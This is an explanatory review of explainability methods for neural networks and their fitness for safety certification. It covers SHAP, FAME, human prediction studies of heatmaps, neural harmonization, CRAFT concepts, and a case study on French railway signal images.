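Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a small example of how scores can mislead. A simple decision tree has three inputs, and whenever the first equals 1, the output is ½ regardless of the other two. The abductive explanation in such a case is the first input alone. SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on game theory, gives the first input a score of 0 and the two irrelevant inputs scores of −0.0625 and −0.25. He calculates these scores exactly, so sampling error is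 not the cause. SHAP measures how each input moves the output away from its average, so an assessor who read the scores as a list of what the decision depends on would wrongly pick the two irrelevant inputs and leave out the first.

The main objection to the logical approach is that it has worked only on small models. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), an early paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, acknowledges concerns about scale and suggests that exact explanations could at least serve as a benchmark for faster methods. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, reports that the best exact methods could handle networks with a few tens of neurons. It raises this to several hundred by requiring the guarantee to hold only within a chosen distance of the input, which allows the use of existing tools for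 checking robustness. But the proof then covers only small changes to the input, the same limitation as EVA's. Exact explanations can also be too long for a person to take in.

### FAME

The most recent attempt to close the gap, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), comes from Toulouse and Jerusalem. It combines the logical definition with the kind of bounds that EVA uses. *FAME* states that hybrids such as EVA "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". Ducoffe is an author of both papers, and DEEL and ANITI supported the new one.

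FAME looks for pixels it can leave out of the explanation. Testing them one at a time is slow, and the results can't be safely combined, because two pixels may each be harmless alone but flip the answer together. FAME instead uses the bounds to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead in the worst case. If the lead is 10, FAME can leave out pixels that could reduce it by 2, 3 and 4, because the total is only 9. It then tightens the bounds by recalculating them with most of the remaining pixels held fixed, and repeats the process. The pixels left at the end are certain to be sufficient. Some may be unnecessary, because loose bounds overstate the reductions, and only a slower exact solver can remove those.

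The researchers compared FAME with VERIX+, the best earlier method, on four small networks for digits and traffic signs. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, while VERIX+'s averaged 338 pixels and took 185 seconds. On a convolutional digit network, FAME followed by an exact check reduced the average from 160 pixels to 114. On one of the traffic-sign networks, FAME was about ten times faster, but its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels against 313. All four networks are tiny by current standards, and one has only two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

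The harder test used a network with five convolutional layers and two residual blocks, a standard component of modern vision models, on CIFAR-10 pictures of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME produced an explanation for every picture it processed, which Boumazouza and colleagues believe is a first for a network of this type. The main stage took about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor and removed an average of 476 pixels from the explanation. They report only 241 pixels removed for the complete procedure, although the extra steps should only ever remove more, and they do not explain the difference.

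If the lower figure is right, the average explanation still contains 783 of the 1,024 pixels. The proof is valid, but an engineer learns little from being shown three quarters of the picture. The proof also covers only brightness changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, which are too small to see. The pictures are far smaller than those a runway camera would take.

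## Do the explanations help people check a model?

Heatmaps helped people predict a network's behaviour in two of the three situations that Serre's group tested. They did not help in the third, where the task was to understand the mistakes of an accurate network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment as part of DEEL and reported it in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They cite the DEEL white paper for their starting view that AI systems may be unsafe to deploy even when they are very accurate.

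### The experiment

The experiment measures understanding by people's ability to predict. If an explanation has helped them understand how a network works, they should be able to predict its output for an image they haven't seen. This is a stricter test than asking whether they trust the network or like the explanation, because people can find a wrong explanation convincing.

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the data from 723 of them after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups also saw a heatmap with each of the first five images. Nobody saw heatmaps with the new images, because a heatmap can give away the answer.

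There were three scenarios:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network had learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families that have similar leaf shapes, so participants had to learn which finer details mattered, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would go wrong.

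With the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people who simply named the animal would do badly.

Each scenario had eight groups. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different attribution method, and one saw no explanation. The last saw a sham heatmap that marked visually striking parts of the photograph and was unrelated to the network. This controlled for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay closer attention. The six methods did not include Sobol or EVA.

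The researchers then calculated a Utility score for each method:

Utility = (accuracy at predicting the network after training with explanations) ÷ (accuracy after training without them)

Accuracy here means agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right. Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late layer in the network to make heatmaps. With the huskies, people who had seen these heatmaps correctly predicted about 82.5% of the network's answers on average, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore 82.5 ÷ 61.6, or 1.34. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

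| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Sham heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both of the first two scenarios. Saliency, the plain gradient map, was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves. This is a problem for an assessor, who has to choose a method before knowing what kind of fault the network has. In *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, an overview for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) similarly write that no method has achieved consensus after more than ten years of research.

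The participants were laypeople who saw 15 training images in a few minutes, while an assessor would have expertise and far more time. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for expertise and that the best explanation for a novice may not be best for an expert. The results are therefore better evidence of which situations are hard than of how well a professional would do.

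### Why faithful heatmaps could be useless

Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to measure how faithfully the heatmaps reflected what drove the network's answers. The heatmaps for the foxes did no worse than the others, so low faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure there. Across the other two scenarios, faithfulness and Utility were weakly and possibly negatively related, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

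The deletion test involves only the heatmap and the network. It can show that the pixels around a fox's ear affect the network's answer, but not whether a person learns anything from seeing the ear highlighted. The network might be responding to the ear's shape, its colour or the fur around it. Someone who doesn't know which can't predict what the network will answer for the next fox image.

The researchers also considered whether some heatmaps were too complicated to read. They estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler heatmaps were more useful with the huskies, but the result for the leaves was unclear, and complexity did not explain the failure on the foxes.

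A third measure correlated better with how useful the heatmaps were. For each method, the researchers used a standard estimate of how alike two image patches look to people to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and the fox regions looked very alike under every method. That makes sense because highlighting a snowy background almost gives the answer away, which isn't true of highlighting the ears of two similar foxes. But the evidence is a correlation over six methods and three scenarios, and the scenarios also differed in other ways, including the network used.

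Fel draws two hypotheses from this in his thesis. The first is that the networks' strategies are too unlike human ones for people to follow, in which case engineers could choose or train an equally accurate network that is easier to predict. The second is that heatmaps are inadequate because they show which parts of an image influence a model's output but not what the model detects there.

### Making networks more like people

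In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested the first hypothesis on 84 networks. They correlated each network's gradient maps with the maps from ClickMe, the game in which players had marked the informative parts of pictures. They then divided the result by the correlation between different groups of players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

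The network that agreed most with people reached only 38% agreement. Beyond a certain point, more accurate networks agreed with people less. The most accurate one classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its agreement was 22%, about the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. As a control, the researchers averaged all the human maps, which produced roughly a blob in the middle of the picture. Only half of the networks agreed with people better than this blob did.

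Their remedy, the "neural harmonizer", adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

λ controls how much the human maps influence training. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur, using only the regions that each map marks as more important than average. Training also includes a standard penalty on large weights. With a vision transformer, a common network that processes an image as patches, harmonization raised agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy by 4%. Agreement also rose in the three other networks, although one gained almost no accuracy.

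A separate experiment partly answers the possible objection that the researchers only taught the network to produce human-looking maps. In it, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. As more of the important features became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's did, although nobody had trained it to do this.

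The experiments measured agreement and accuracy rather than Utility, so they don't establish that people can better predict what a harmonized network will do. Harmonization could also make an assessor's work harder, because a heatmap centred on the runway is weaker evidence that a detector relies on the runway if engineers trained the detector to produce such heatmaps. The paper credits ANITI and several American agencies for funding, but not DEEL.

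### From heatmaps to concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses the second hypothesis and comes from DEEL, with ANITI and American funding. Earlier concept tests, such as the one in Xplique, required the user to supply the examples, so they could only check for faults that someone already suspected. CRAFT finds the concepts automatically, so it might expose faults that nobody had thought to test for.

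The method starts with images that the network assigns to one class, including wrongly classified ones. It cuts them into crops, feeds these through the network and records the activity of one layer in a table A, with a row for each crop. It then uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, a pattern of activity that recurs across crops. Each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. No amount can be negative, so each crop is a sum of concepts that can't cancel each other out. In an invented example, a crop from a runway picture might be 0.9 of one concept and 0.4 of another. An engineer would look at the crops with the most of each concept and might label the first "painted markings" and the second "approach lights".

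A concept that people recognise may still have little effect on the network's answer, so CRAFT ranks the concepts by their total Sobol indices. To estimate these, it randomly reduces the amount of each concept, rather than darkening parts of the image, then rebuilds the layer's activity from the altered amounts and runs the rest of the network. In deletion and insertion tests on concepts, this ranking was more faithful than the main earlier method's. CRAFT also produces a heatmap for each concept, showing where it occurs in a picture.

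In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does not explain the mistake. The two concepts CRAFT identified as most influential were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and something like ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. The network had apparently treated the spacesuit as ski pants.

CRAFT can split a concept that mixes several things by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeating the analysis at an earlier layer. The researchers tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. With the smaller concepts, laypeople's accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. Machine learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

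On the Utility test, CRAFT scored 1.53 for the huskies, 1.15 for the leaves and 0.87 for the foxes. The husky result is impressive, because people predicted 94% of the network's answers. CRAFT's lead on the leaves is tiny, with 86% accuracy compared with 85% for the best heatmaps. The figures for heatmaps and for no explanation exactly match those of the earlier study, so the researchers probably reused them and tested CRAFT on people recruited later. This makes small differences even less reliable.

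The fox result counts against the second hypothesis. If heatmaps had failed there only because they didn't show what the network was responding to, concepts should have helped. But people shown concepts predicted 52% of the network's answers, close to guessing, compared with 60% for people given no explanation. The concepts may have looked too similar for laypeople to tell apart, or the network's errors may not follow a rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples. Fel and colleagues say only that the scenario needs more work.

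They also point out that the factorization can have more than one solution, although repeated runs gave similar results. Some concepts are hard to name, and people may read into them what they expect to find. In a safety case, two assessors could look at the same image crops and disagree about what the network had learned.

### The white railway signals

Fel tried both kinds of explanation on FRSign, a public dataset of more than 100,000 images of French railway signals. SNCF and the technological research institute IRT SystemX created the dataset to support work on autonomous trains. The images come from 393 video sequences and show six types of signal. Fel used crops around the signals. He kept each sequence entirely in either the training or the test set because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. His best network, a ResNet-50, identified 92% of the test signals correctly.

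For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps centred on the lights, as an engineer would hope. They also helped with studying errors. Some apparent mistakes turned out to be wrong labels, and in other pictures glare or a camera problem had hidden the signal's true colour.

For the white signals, by contrast, the heatmaps highlighted areas away from the lights, in no consistent place, even when the network identified the signals correctly. Fel then generated images that strongly activated the network's output for "white", which suggested that the network might be using the outline of the signal's frame. CRAFT's most important concept for white was what he calls a "shear effect" at the borders of the images. He took this as support for the frame explanation and concluded that the dataset probably contained a bias that more varied images could reduce.

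An assessor could reasonably conclude that the network's accuracy on white signals is not good evidence that it recognises white lights. This finding is valuable because it can't be seen in the overall figure of 92%. It also suggests a direct test, in which engineers replace the borders of the images and check whether the answers change. Without such a test, the network's reliance on the border remains a well-supported suspicion. Fel already suspected the edges when he looked at CRAFT's concepts, which made it easier for him to see what he expected.

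The assessor could not conclude that the network was safe for the other colours. CRAFT also found less important concepts that contributed to the answers for orange, red, yellow and violet. Fel calls them "support concepts" and warns they may be shortcuts that a heatmap of the most important pixels would miss. A heatmap centred on a red light therefore doesn't prove that the network relies only on the light.

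The exercise was also far from a certification. A train's system would first have to find the signal in the full camera image, while Fel's networks received pictures already cropped around it. If the border effect came from the cropping, it might disappear in service, and the network's accuracy on white signals could fall with it. Fel trained the networks to compare explanation tools, and reaching the highest accuracy wasn't his main goal. Elsewhere in the thesis, he says only that SNCF "could need" explainability. The FRSign exercise therefore shows that the methods can find a plausible fault in an industrial partner's data, but not that SNCF has used them to approve a system.

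Fel also co-wrote a 2023 paper on railway signals that uses conformal prediction, which attaches statistical guarantees to a model's outputs. These guarantees are closer to the kind of evidence that certification engineers already accept, and they do not require anyone to understand how the network reaches its answers.

### After the thesis

By the end of the thesis, Fel was working towards a general theory of concepts. He and his co-authors describe CRAFT and its rivals as forms of dictionary learning, which represents data as combinations of a limited set of building blocks. They also group images by the concept that mattered most to the network's answer. The groups for espresso include foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. An engineer could use such groups to find images that the network classifies for a bad reason, without inspecting every image.

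Research at Harvard, where Fel had collaborators during his doctorate, has since moved to the computations that produce concepts. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that concept methods explain what information a network holds but not how it arises. It studies attention, the step in which a transformer's image patches exchange information. The method splits each patch's activity into an overall average, a part that depends on the patch's position and a remainder that depends on the picture's content, then measures how much each part contributes to the exchange. In the two transformers studied, exchanges based on content dominated.

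The introduction mentions that hospitals and other safety-critical settings use vision transformers, but it does not mention certification. The paper is about how the networks work and whether they process images as people do. One paper cannot establish where the research as a whole is going, but this one is less relevant to an assessor's needs than CRAFT was.
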